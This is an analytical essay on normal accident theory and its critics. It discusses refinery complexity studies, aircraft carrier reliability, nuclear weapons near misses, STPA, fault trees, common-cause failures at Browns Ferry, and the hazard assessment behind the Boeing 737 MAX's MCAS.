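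The article grew out of a doctoral dissertation that covered 36 refineries operating from 1992 to 1997, which Sammarco describes in detail. Wolf treated a refinery as a set of unit processes, of which there can be up to 15 distinct kinds, connected by pipes. The points where pipes and processes meet are nodes, and it is there that operators monitor and control parameters such as flow, pressure and temperature. Wolf estimated how many states each parameter could take and multiplied these numbers together, first over all the parameters at a node, then over all the nodes in a process, and finally over all the processes in the plant:

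C = ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ ∏ₖ Qᵢⱼₖ

Here Qᵢⱼₖ is the number of possible states of parameter k at node j of process i, and C is the maximum number of states the whole refinery could be in. A tiny plant with two processes, three nodes in each, and a temperature and a pressure at every node would have 12 parameters. If each could be low, normal or high, C would be 3 to the power 12, or 531,441. Adding one more parameter with three states would triple C. Wolf used the index only to rank refineries.

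Wolf measured coupling by the type of manufacturing process. Continuous processes run in a fixed order, depend on timing and have little slack, so he classed them as more tightly coupled than batch and semi-continuous processes, which allow more freedom in timing and sequence. He measured accidents by the number of fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous materials. Refineries that combined high complexity with tight coupling had more of them, as the theory predicts. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow praises an early version of the work, by Wolf and Berniker, for measuring complexity and coupling effectively and says that it "supports and even extends" the theory.

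The result supports Perrow less than it appears to, because the index is close to a count of parts. If every parameter has the same number of states, ranking refineries by C gives the same order as ranking them by their number of parameters. Nodes are points of connection, so a plant with more junctions scores higher, but the formula doesn't account for what affects what. Suppose two temperatures, each with three states, always rise and fall together. They have only three joint states, but the index counts nine, as it would for two unrelated temperatures. A plant with more parameters probably also has more pipes, seals and valves that can leak, so one would expect more releases even if each came from a single broken part.

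The accident measure does not remove this doubt, because it counts all releases, fires and explosions, mixing system accidents with the more common component failures. To test the theory's distinctive claim, researchers would have to read the investigation of each event and classify it, preferably without knowing how complex the refinery was. It would also help to compare plants of similar size whose parts are connected differently.

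Money complicates the question further. Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, examined 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship between a refinery's available resources and its accidental releases (p = 0.01). Wolf suggested that tight coupling may result from managers' decisions under budget pressure as well as the manufacturing process. *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, which describes a sample of the same size from the same years, controlled for complexity and coupling and still found a relationship between resources and releases. Available resources were also related to the plants' rate of workplace injuries and illnesses, but capital spending on health, safety and the environment had no significant relationship with either outcome.

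The link with resources has at least two possible explanations. A refinery short of money may cut its spare staff, stocks and time, so that a small fault spreads before anyone can contain it. This is tight coupling as Perrow defines it, but the original classification would miss it because that classification depends only on the type of process. Or the refinery may put off repairs, so that more parts break. That would be an ordinary management failure of the kind Hopkins emphasises, and explaining it would require no theory of interactions. The correlations are compatible with both explanations. The link with injuries slightly favours the management explanation, since most workplace injuries do not require an unforeseen combination of failures.

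Wolf showed that researchers can rate plants by explicit rules and compare the ratings with accidents, which Hopkins's criticism had made doubtful. But the findings support Perrow's conclusion no better than they support the modest one that larger and less flexible refineries have more accidents. As Sammarco points out, the index applies only to refineries, so researchers cannot use it to determine whether a refinery is more complex than an airliner or a hospital.

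### Sammarco's light-control experiment

Sammarco (2005) measured whether people understand a system, rather than waiting for accidents. *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* tested this approach on a simulated office lighting system. Sensors detected movement, daylight, the door's position and whether the lights were on. The system adjusted two groups of lights to suit an occupied or empty room, and users could override it with push buttons.

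Sammarco used a formal description of what the system had to do to derive a graph in which each variable was a point and each dependency an arrow. He proposed 15 measures of the graph to represent three of the 13 traits that Perrow lists for complexity and coupling, namely interconnection, common-mode connections and multiple controls. He based the measurement of common-mode connections, for instance, on how many arrows left a point, since a variable that feeds many others can disturb them all.

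He measured interconnection by cyclomatic complexity, which software engineers had developed to count the independent paths through a program. It equals the number of links minus the number of points, plus two. Four points in a single line have three links, which gives 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. Adding four links among the same points raises it to five. Engineers have found faults in this measure too. The total for a program made of several separate graphs is the sum of the parts, which leaves out any complexity that arises between them.

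Thirty-two volunteers from a US occupational safety institute carried out three sets of typical tasks, each in a more complex and a simpler version. Half did the versions in a different order from the rest, so that practice or tiredness would not favour one version. After each set, the volunteers rated from one to five how predictable and usable the system was and how easily they could observe its condition. Observers' notes also counted towards the scores. Sammarco discarded four volunteers' answers because their ratings were almost uniformly high and conflicted with what the observers saw.

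The volunteers found the more complex versions worse in all three respects. The difference was greatest for predictability, where the median ratings were between 2.4 and 2.7 for the complex versions and between 4.3 and 5 for the simple ones. Five of the 15 measures passed Sammarco's test for a correlation with the ratings. A version of cyclomatic complexity had the strongest correlation, with a coefficient of 0.54, and the other four had coefficients of about 0.3.

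This is useful evidence on one half of Perrow's idea, that some structures are hard for people to understand. Sammarco could also calculate the measures from the requirements alone, before anyone writes the software and while changes are still cheap. The experiment did not test the other half of the idea, which concerns failures that combine, because the volunteers did routine tasks with a working system. It also did not connect their ratings with accidents. Sammarco acknowledges that the measures cannot predict outcomes, and that nobody knows whether the same five would matter in another system. The second limitation is serious because he chose the five from 15 candidates using a single set of data. Most of the volunteers also had technical jobs, so other users might have found the complex versions even more confusing.

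### Links that nobody has recorded

Sammarco's measures omit ten of Perrow's traits, including physical proximity and limited understanding of the process. A graph of requirements cannot capture them because requirements don't specify accidental interactions, such as two tanks leaking into each other. Wolf's index is similarly limited because it counts only the parameters that operators monitor and control. At Three Mile Island no instrument measured the water level over the core, so such an index would have omitted the most important variable. Bank complexity scores and stability formulas for financial networks also depend on what someone has thought to record.

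The six-part example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose the engineers' matrix contains the chain from A to F, with a propagation cost of 58%, but F stands next to A and can overheat it. Nobody designed that link, so it is not in the matrix. By missing this one link out of six, the engineers get 58% when the true figure is 100%.

If the links recorded in a matrix are genuine, the propagation cost calculated from them is a minimum, because adding a missing link can never reduce the number of pairs that can reach each other. A regulator can therefore use a high figure to challenge a company's claim that its subsystems are isolated from one another, but a low figure does not confirm the claim, because the company may not have searched thoroughly for links.

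Within that limit, a matrix can reveal some interactions that people have overlooked. Engineers may know every direct link in a plant without having traced those links through five or six steps, which a computer can do for thousands of parts. The method would also find the rarely used water valves that Perrow describes, if they still appeared on the plant's drawings. Michelson had traced such a chain by hand before the accident at Three Mile Island. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* is a harder case, because the path from the cargo to the engine room did not exist until a wreck tore the hull open.

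## Can organisation or engineering prevent system accidents?

Nobody can list every possible interaction in a plant beforehand, so any way of preventing system accidents has to work without such a list. Perrow believed that only redesigning or abandoning the most dangerous systems would be enough. A group of researchers at Berkeley replied that well-trained people in the right kind of organisation can catch trouble before it spreads. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson and several colleagues disagreed with both, arguing that designers can rule out whole classes of accident without predicting each one.

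### Perrow's dilemma and the trouble with safeguards

Perrow argues that a tightly coupled system needs central control, because events move quickly in a fixed order and only the people at the top can see the state of the whole. A system with complex interactions needs operators close to the equipment to be free to act, because only they can work out what an odd combination of small faults is doing. Perrow doubts in *Accidents, Normal* that one organisation can do both. He found that risky systems mostly erred towards central control, which designers and managers tend to prefer. The crew at Three Mile Island had the worst of both arrangements, since they had to decide on the spot but followed a procedure that experts elsewhere had written for a different accident.

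Perrow argued that adding safeguards does not solve the problem, because every safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest. The usual example is Fermi 1, a demonstration reactor cooled by liquid sodium, about 30 miles from Detroit. According to Touran (2022), its builders fitted zirconium segments to a conical flow guide below the core in 1959, to limit the damage if the vessel broke or the core lost all its coolant. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* recounts that in June and August 1966, workers found that the sodium coming out of some fuel assemblies was far hotter than the sodium from others, in places by nearly 50 per cent. They tried moving assemblies around the core. On 5 October, with the reactor at about 30 per cent of full power, radiation alarms sounded and the reactor shut down. A piece of the zirconium had broken off and blocked 97 per cent of the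 coolant flow to two assemblies, which partly melted. According to HyperPhysics' *Fermi I Breeder Reactor*, nobody saw the loose piece until August 1967, when staff lowered a periscope into the vessel.

The Fermi reactor restarted years after the accident, once its owners had removed the flow guides, which suggests to the Union of Concerned Scientists that the plant had never needed them. Dulac and colleagues, who cite the case in support of Perrow, are wrong to write that the accident disabled the reactor permanently. The case shows that a safeguard can cause the kind of accident it was meant to limit, but it is poor evidence that such accidents are inevitable. One part broke and obstructed the flow, which looks more like a component failure than an interaction of several faults. A reviewer who asked what would happen if the liner came loose could have caught the problem by reviewing the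 design.

Redundancy, the practice of adding spare parts or channels that take over when the first ones fail, has a different weakness, which is that a single cause can disable them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose each of two pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million. But if a shared cause, such as a mechanic's habit of fitting a seal wrongly, also disables both once in 10,000 attempts, the pair fails about 101 times in a million, roughly a hundred times as often as the designers expected. A third pump with the same fault would barely help. Dulac and colleagues describe a three-engined Lockheed L-1011 that lost oil pressure in every engine after leaving Miami because mechanics had not fitted sealing rings to any of the three oil plugs. Backups can also make people bolder. Managers approved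 the last launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* partly because the booster joint had a second seal behind the first, but the failure of the first led to the failure of the second.

### What the Berkeley researchers saw on aircraft carriers

High reliability theory began with researchers watching organisations at work instead of reading accident reports. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) describe flight operations aboard US Navy aircraft carriers. Their group, which was also studying air traffic control and a Californian electricity company, followed two carriers, the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, under four captains, through training and across the Pacific, and talked to sailors of all ranks. By ordinary standards the ships should have been accident-prone, because almost the whole crew changed every 40 months and probably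 no one in the Navy knew all the tasks involved.

On the flight deck, the researchers found that even the lowest-ranking sailor had the authority, and the duty, to halt operations on seeing a danger. They had expected a constant series of formal orders. Superiors might criticise the sailor's judgement later but would not punish him for being wrong. Officers from different units argued over the next day's flying until they agreed on a plan, and rarely had to refer a deadlock to higher authority. The theory's answer to Perrow's dilemma, as the organisational psychologist Karl Weick argued it, was that if training gives everyone the same responses, people can act on their own without working against each other, while the chain of command stays in place.

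Redundancy also looked more useful at sea than in Perrow's examples. The arresting gear, the cable system that stops landing aircraft, has four engines, and a separate team sets each one by hand to suit the aircraft's weight. Up to a dozen people listen to the settings over the ship's communication lines and react to anything unusual. The *Enterprise* recorded its 250,000th arrested landing in April 1987. Those landings had required about a million settings, and there was no record of a wrong one causing the loss of an aircraft.

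That record is less remarkable than it sounds. The researchers themselves put the rate of serious setting errors at about one in a million, based on the recollections of experienced crew across the fleet. At that rate a ship has a 37 per cent chance of making a million settings without a serious error, so the *Enterprise* may have been typical. The figure also covers only one way of losing an aircraft. Dulac and colleagues point out that carrier landings have a fairly high accident rate compared with many other hazardous activities. Roberts defines an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organisation still in business would meet this definition.

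Some of what Rochlin and colleagues saw supports Perrow. A carrier takes as many aircraft and spares as it can so that losses will not cripple it, but the crowding makes moving them around the deck more dangerous. Good habits were also easy to disrupt. When the Navy shortened one ship's training period by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the risks were visibly higher.

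The researchers also chose organisations with good records, so they could not tell which practices had produced those records and which were shared by poorly performing organisations. *Organizing for Reliability* acknowledges that the units they studied did not necessarily represent the larger organisations to which they belonged. Moreover, no accident can count against the theory if an organisation can lose its high-reliability label just beforehand. For example, APSF (2003), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, concludes that the US submarine *Greeneville*, which struck a Japanese fishing boat after two crew members failed to question their captain as their jobs required, went from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours".

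### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly classified records of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. The arsenal was a hard case for Perrow's theory because its safety record appeared excellent. If high reliability theory was right, the records should show leaders who put safety first, backups that worked and organisations that learned from their mistakes.

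The book's chapter on redundancy describes the crash of a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs near Thule air base in Greenland in January 1968. The base had a radar to detect Soviet missiles, and the bomber's mission was to watch the base so that, if commanders lost contact with the radar, they could check whether the cause was an attack or a breakdown. The crash didn't cause a nuclear explosion, but it showed that the safeguard had created a new way to cause a false alarm. If the bomber had hit the base, the United States could have lost the radar and its backup together, and distant commanders might have thought a war was starting.

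Sagan found high reliability theory inadequate. According to *Accidents, Normal*, he found that training was ineffective, organisations often failed to learn from accidents, and some of the lessons they drew made matters worse. Production pressure, "macho" values and the interests of the many groups that ran the nuclear forces took priority over safety. People also had limited time and attention for problems that arrived in no particular order.

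No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, observe that the same near misses can be read as a run of luck or as proof of a well-defended system. Borrie (2014), in *A Limit to Safety*, takes the first reading and applies Perrow's theory to the systems that keep nuclear weapons on alert. Counting near misses cannot show which reading is right, but the test also considered whether organisations corrected known faults, and archives show that they often did not.

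The study weakens high reliability theory more than it supports Perrow. Rivalry between units and reluctance to report mistakes can cause accidents in a system of any structure, and they resemble the management failures that Hopkins blames for Three Mile Island. Perrow welcomed them as another reason why accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, but they equally suggest that interactive complexity explains less than he claimed.

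### Leveson's reply to both sides

Leveson and colleagues accept that aircraft carriers and air traffic control do many things well, but deny that they are the kind of system Perrow feared. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it. Rochlin and his Berkeley colleagues had partly conceded this in a footnote, where they explain that civil controllers "deliberately stay far away from the edge" and keep aircraft five miles apart. Carriers in peacetime also have slack, since officers can delay or divert aircraft and cancel flying in bad weather.

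The argument is more convincing about coupling than about complexity. Dulac and colleagues call carrier operations relatively simple, but when one of the Berkeley team experimented with the ship's model of the flight deck, he or she parked the aircraft so badly that the crew would have had to push one overboard to free the rest. The carriers seem to have had plenty of awkward interactions, but also enough slack in peacetime to deal with them.

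The sailor on an aircraft carrier has the authority only to stop a landing, which is nearly always safe because there is little other traffic around the ship. Breaking off a landing at a busy airport is riskier, and Leveson and colleagues mention near misses with aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. At Three Mile Island, neither continuing the injection nor cutting it was clearly safe. Perrow's dilemma is therefore avoidable where there is a safe default that anyone may choose, and designers can sometimes create one.

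Safety is also an unusually easy priority for the organisations that the Berkeley group picked, because it is most of their purpose, whereas a chemical company exists to make chemicals. Leveson and colleagues found that SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight, came closest to giving safety absolute priority. In 45 years the Navy had lost no submarine in the programme through a failure of the hull. But the programme covers only flooding and recovery from it. Flooding is disastrous for the Navy's other goals too, so preventing it seldom conflicts with them.

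Dulac and colleagues object that redundancy is the only engineering remedy Perrow considers, and that it is among the most expensive and least effective. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections, or shape plugs so that only the right ones fit together. They need not foresee every cause of an accident, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing why a ship might sink. But lifeboats can themselves contribute to an accident. Extra lifeboats had helped to make the *Eastland*, a Great Lakes passenger ship, top-heavy when it capsized three years after the *Titanic* sank. The Union of Concerned Scientists liken the Fermi accident to that capsizing.

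The charge is also unfair to Perrow's later work. *Accidents, Normal* recommends making dangerous systems smaller, more linear and more loosely coupled, moving them away from cities, and making their owners pay for accidents. It mentions Canadian reactors that are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient. Leveson and colleagues likewise say that simpler, decoupled designs are often less efficient. They and Perrow disagree about how much safety a society can gain this way with trade-offs it will accept. Perrow expected owners to refuse the trade-offs, while Leveson's group thinks acceptable designs usually exist.

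A second objection is that accident rates don't match Perrow's chart. Leveson and colleagues note that airliners are in his most dangerous cell but rarely crash, while mining is much lower on the chart and has a terrible record. They add that oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents although Perrow puts manufacturing among the safer systems, but they misread him here, because he puts chemical plants in the dangerous cell. Perrow also did not claim that complex systems have more accidents of every kind. A mine can kill many people through roof falls, which everyone understands. The low crash rate of airliners is still evidence against using the chart as a general ranking of danger.

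### How STPA looks for unsafe interactions

Leveson's proposal starts from the difference between reliability and safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires. A system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses, and it can be unsafe even when every part works perfectly. The standard example is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999, in which the legs, the engines and the software all met their specifications. When the legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors produced a brief spurious signal, as expected. The software's designers had been told only that a signal from the legs would mean touchdown, so the program treated the signal as a landing and switched off the engines, and the lander fell to the surface.

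System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such combinations during design. It treats safety as a control problem, where a controller may be a person, a program, a company or a regulator. Its four steps, applied to the lander, are as follows.

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that lead to them. Here the loss is the spacecraft, and the hazard is reaching the ground too fast. They turn the hazard into a constraint: the engines must stay on until touchdown.
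2. They draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The software commands the engines, and the leg sensors report to the software.
3. They take each command and ask when it would be unsafe. A controller might fail to give a command, give it in the wrong circumstances, give it too early or too late, or stop or continue it at the wrong moment. Shutting down the engines above the surface violates the constraint.
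4. They ask what could bring that about. Every controller acts on a model of the process, meaning its picture of what is going on. The software would shut the engines down early if it wrongly registered a landing, so the analysts look for anything that could produce that error, including the legs' behaviour as they unfold.

Engineers could then require the software to ignore the leg sensors until the craft is close to the ground. A second leg sensor of the same kind might not have helped, because it could have produced the same signal.

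The method works backwards from the harm, so analysts do not need a complete list of faults to start. At Three Mile Island, they could have identified "operators cut the injection while the core is losing water" in the third step without imagining a leaking polisher. In the fourth, they would have asked what might persuade operators that the core was covered, and the water level in the pressurizer is the obvious answer. Michelson reasoned in much the same way on paper. But a crucial step still depends on someone's imagination, and working through a famous accident is easier than analysing a new design. STPA also has less to offer where no controller is involved. No controller's command sent the cargo of the *Dauntless Colocotronis* into the engine room, so an analyst would have needed to think of the torn hull first.

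The same reasoning extends to regulators. Dulac and colleagues apply it to the contamination of the water supply in Walkerton, Canada, which made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The authorities had closed a government water-testing laboratory and left testing to private companies, which had no duty to report bacteria to the responsible ministries. Officials had an outdated picture of the water because the information that should have corrected it no longer reached them.

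The argument for the approach is stronger than the evidence that it reduces accidents. Leveson and colleagues list applications to the shuttle programme, missile defence and outpatient surgery. In a simulation of NASA's plans to return to the Moon, they found that hurrying development would shorten it by less than 2 per cent, because of rework, and would badly damage safety. These studies show that the method yields specific advice, but they do not compare accident rates in organisations that used it with rates in similar ones that did not. The general claim that accidents come from inadequate control is also nearly true by definition, since any accident can be described as a constraint that nobody enforced.

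### What the famous disasters leave of Perrow's theory

In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow attributed Bhopal, Chernobyl, *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* to avoidable mistakes, although readers have often counted the major disasters of the 1980s as vindicating him. Rochlin and colleagues listed Bhopal and Chernobyl among the accidents that met his criteria, and a 2000 review of *Normal Accidents* in *Technology Review* said all four disasters had borne out his warnings perfectly.

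Perrow used money and power to explain why avoidable accidents still happen in such dangerous systems. Owners push production, investigators blame operators so that nobody has to redesign the plant, and the public bears much of the loss. These pressures can cause accidents even in systems without interactive complexity or tight coupling. He reports that one large reinsurance company found it earned more by moving premiums between currencies than by insuring property well. It cut its inspectors and took on riskier buildings, and more of the buildings it insured burned.

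Bhopal also led him to argue that catastrophes need a great deal of bad luck. The US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have killed as many people as Bhopal, but the wind, the time of day or the distance from houses prevented it. This weakens any argument that a plant is safe because it has had no disasters, since it may have had the failure and escaped the consequences by luck.

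The concession weakens Perrow's argument considerably. He wanted society to abandon some technologies because system accidents in them could be catastrophic, but most of the catastrophes he discusses had other causes. The accidents he still classes as system accidents are Three Mile Island, several close calls at other nuclear plants, and a number of chemical, aircraft and shipping accidents with limited damage. He also praises a study by the sociologist Scott Snook of how two American fighters shot down two helicopters full of UN peacekeeping officials. The weather was clear and the helicopters were on an announced flight plan, but many small mistakes and mismatches between units combined on this one sortie out of more than 1,000.

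Perrow's warning about safeguards holds up better because it never depended on his narrow definition of a system accident. The publisher's description of *Normal Accidents* illustrates the warning with Chernobyl, where a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Chernobyl can support the warning even though Perrow does not count it as a system accident. His explanation of why operators become confused also holds up, as does his advice to loosen coupling, which Leveson's group shares.

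The claim that system accidents are inevitable is harder to defend, because inevitability does not distinguish complex systems from linear ones. If an accident has a constant probability *p* in each year of a plant's operation, the chance of at least one in *n* plant-years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as *n* grows. With a probability of one in 10,000, a fleet of 400 plants has a 63 per cent chance of an accident within 25 years and a 98 per cent chance within a century. Accidents at dams, which Perrow calls linear, are inevitable in the same sense, as is any accident that is possible every year. The theory also sets no date, so a long period without an accident does not refute it.

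Perrow's treatment of the year 2000 computer problem had the same defect. According to the *Technology Review* piece, he wrote beforehand that if the New Year was quiet, either systems were less interdependent than people thought or the preparations had worked. He was more candid about the chart. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues reproduce, he admits that he may have inferred some systems' positions from a rough idea of how often they had system accidents, and sees "no way to avoid this possible circularity" without testing the scheme on new systems.

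Perrow's theory would be testable if it dropped the word "inevitable" and the condition that everyone had tried hard to be safe. It would then predict that unforeseen combinations of failures cause a larger share of accidents in complex, tightly coupled designs than in others. If the shares were equal, the theory would be wrong. Wolf's refinery study could not test this prediction because it did not separate accidents caused by such combinations from other accidents.

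## Why did nuclear and aircraft regulators miss interactions?

Regulators must judge a new reactor or airliner before it has a safety record. Nuclear regulators came to rely on multiplying the probabilities of separate failures. Aviation regulators approve a design largely part by part and, when a manufacturer modifies an existing airliner, focus on the changes. Both methods work well for complicated systems but fail when parts analysts treated as separate affect one another.

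Testing alone cannot show that an airliner's safety-critical systems are reliable enough. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, points out that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects each of these systems to run for more than a billion hours, on average, between failures. To demonstrate this, a single test system would have to run for over 114,000 years without failing. Engineers therefore test the parts and calculate the reliability of the whole system.

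### Fault trees and the Reactor Safety Study

A fault tree starts with the event that engineers want to prevent, such as a loss of cooling, and works down through the failures that could cause it. Failures that must happen together meet at an AND gate, where the analyst multiplies their probabilities if they are independent. Failures that are each enough alone meet at an OR gate, where the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate enough if they are small. An event tree works forward from an initial fault, such as a broken pipe, through the success or failure of each safeguard. Probabilistic risk assessment combines the two to estimate how often each kind of accident will happen and how much harm it will do.

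Fault trees can represent interactions, but only those that someone has already thought of. Suppose either of two pumps can cool a reactor, and the cables of both run through one room. An analyst who knows this enters "fire in the cable room" under each pump, and the tree then shows that cooling fails if both pumps break down or if the room burns. An analyst who does not know the cable routes leaves the fire out, and nothing in the calculation reveals the omission.

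The first full use of these methods on nuclear power was the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which the NRC published in October 1975. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, modelled two American plants and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. At that rate, 100 reactors running for 40 years would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one core melt. Charles Perrow is therefore unfair to the study when he describes it, in the extracts collected in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999*, as finding core melts "virtually impossible".

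The study also found that small leaks, ordinary shutdowns that went wrong and human mistakes contributed more to the risk than the rupture of a large pipe. The NRC made poor use of this finding, and four years later the Kemeny Commission criticised it for overlooking these same problems.

The study's precision was harder to defend. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the general method but concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island. Downer cites later estimates ranging from one serious meltdown in 3,600 reactor-years to one in 1,300, roughly six to 15 times Rasmussen's rate. These estimates cover reactors of many designs around the world, so they do not refute Rasmussen's figure, which was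 for two American plants. There will never be enough reactors of those two designs to test his figure properly.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

Such figures are very sensitive to shared causes, which engineers represent with β (beta), the share of one component's failures that also disable its backup. If Q is the probability that one of two pumps fails, the probability that both fail is approximately

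P = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

Take again pumps that each fail once in 1,000 demands, and suppose that β is 10 per cent. The first term is then 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000, and the second adds less than one in a million. If the shared causes disable every pump, they set a floor that extra pumps cannot lower:

| Pumps installed | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if 10% of failures are shared |
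|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Three | 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 10,000 |

Even if only one failure in 1,000 had a shared cause, the chance of losing both pumps would be twice what it would be if the pumps failed independently. To be 95 per cent confident that the share was no higher than one in 1,000, engineers would need to observe about 3,000 pump failures without finding a shared cause. At one failure per 1,000 demands, this would take about three million demands. In practice, engineers therefore assume independence and defend that assumption by inspecting the design.

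Rasmussen's team knew that failures could be linked. In some calculations it used the geometric mean of the probabilities for complete independence and complete dependence. For the two pumps, those are one in a million and one in 1,000, so the geometric mean is about 32 in a million, a third of the figure for a 10 per cent share. This was better than assuming independence, but it had no physical basis, because the formula gives the same answer whether the pumps are side by side in a basement or in separate buildings.

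Aviation has the same difficulty. Downer observes that birds fly in flocks, so a bird strike on one engine makes a strike on the second more likely. An exploding engine can also damage the rest of the aircraft, and spacing engines along the wing reduces this risk but does not remove it.

### The candle at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were sealing gaps where electrical cables passed through a wall, to stop air leaking into the reactor building. They used a candle to look for draughts. The flame set fire to the foam sealant, and the fire spread along the cables. It burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables.

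The plant's first reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems because the pumps, though intact, depended on cables that ran close together. Operators lowered the pressure in the reactor and used pumps intended for other purposes to keep the core covered with water, and the core was not damaged. Rasmussen's study, which was nearly complete, dealt with fires only briefly.

An analyst who had multiplied the failure rates of the cooling pumps would have missed this event, however accurate the rates were. Few people would have listed a candle among the hazards of a nuclear plant, but anyone who had followed the cables through the building could have asked what would happen if that room burned, whatever started the fire.

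In 1980 the NRC required plants to protect the equipment needed for a safe shutdown so that no single fire could disable every set. A plant could separate duplicate cables with a barrier that resisted fire for three hours, or keep them 20 feet apart and install detectors and automatic extinguishers. These measures make the backups less likely to fail together, even without an accurate estimate of how often fires start.

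Analysts also changed their models, adopting the β formula across the industry in the late 1970s and 1980s. A later version, the alpha-factor model, deals with larger groups of components. Analysts use records of past events to estimate what share of failures disable exactly one member of the group, exactly two, and so on. In 2005, the NRC and the industry jointly published a method for fires, in which analysts trace cables room by room and work out what each fire would disable.

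Both approaches have limits. The numerical models usually cover groups of similar components, such as a plant's diesel generators, and assume that future shared causes will resemble those in the records. The fire method looks for links between dissimilar equipment but depends on accurate cable records from the plant. E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, shared Perrow's doubts about adding safeguards. In a passage that *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* reproduces, he complains that every proposed remedy for shared failures was "more components and more complexity in system design". The 1980 fire rule partly meets his objection, because moving equipment farther apart adds no components. But Downer notes that the safety assessments for the Fukushima plant repeated the underlying mistake by treating its backup generators as independent, and that they also underestimated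 the tsunami risk.

### How the 737 MAX acquired MCAS

In the United States, aviation regulators must approve the design and production of every aspect of an aircraft (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Boeing 737 MAX*, 2024). When a manufacturer modifies an approved airliner, however, the FAA's Changed Product Rule requires it to assess the parts it has changed and the areas those changes affect, while the rest can keep its earlier approval. The rule saves effort and has a safety rationale, since engineers know how the old parts behave in service.

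Boeing first obtained approval for the 737 in 1967. When its competitor Airbus announced the fuel-efficient A320neo, Boeing chose to modify the 737 again instead of designing a new aircraft. This was faster and cheaper, and Barkett and colleagues add that approval as a variant would spare airlines costly simulator training for pilots. The result was the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017.

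The Boeing 737 MAX's new engines were larger, and their housings tended to push the nose up when the wing already met the air at a steep angle, known as a high angle of attack. Boeing's remedy included software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by automatically moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Boeing originally intended MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. In March 2016 the company extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect, and raised the largest single movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

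That choice depended on the hazard rating. Manufacturers rate each possible malfunction as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and more serious ratings require stronger protection. No single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing rated unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major", meaning it might reduce control or increase the crew's workload but should not destroy the aircraft. Boeing's pilots tried the more powerful version in a simulator in 2016, and the company kept the rating.

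### Four seconds and a shaking control column

The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, correct it at once and, if it continued, switch off the electric motor that moved it. FAA guidance suggested allowing one second for pilots to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would travel just over one degree, which a pilot could easily overcome. In the crashes, the first activation lasted nine or ten seconds, long enough to move the stabiliser about 2.5 degrees.

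The FAA had written the four-second guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming and how to respond. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the international Joint Authorities Technical Review, found no study that supported the figures for any pilot. It traced the three-second reaction time to the 1960s, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer reaction times, even for events they expected.

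Boeing's simulator tests also left out much of what a real crew would face. The testers moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating the sensor fault that would make MCAS move it. In flight, the false sensor reading that triggered MCAS also set off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn that the wing is about to lose lift, and produced warnings that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

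Boeing's assessment considered a stabiliser fault with an undistracted crew, in effect treating the pilots as a backup to the software. But this was a common-cause failure, in which the same faulty sensor made the software misbehave and set off many alarms that made the problem harder for the pilots to recognise.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. MCAS, which could activate again five seconds after the pilots stopped correcting it, pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The pilots fully countered all but the last few movements before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had reasoned that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would fully correct each one.

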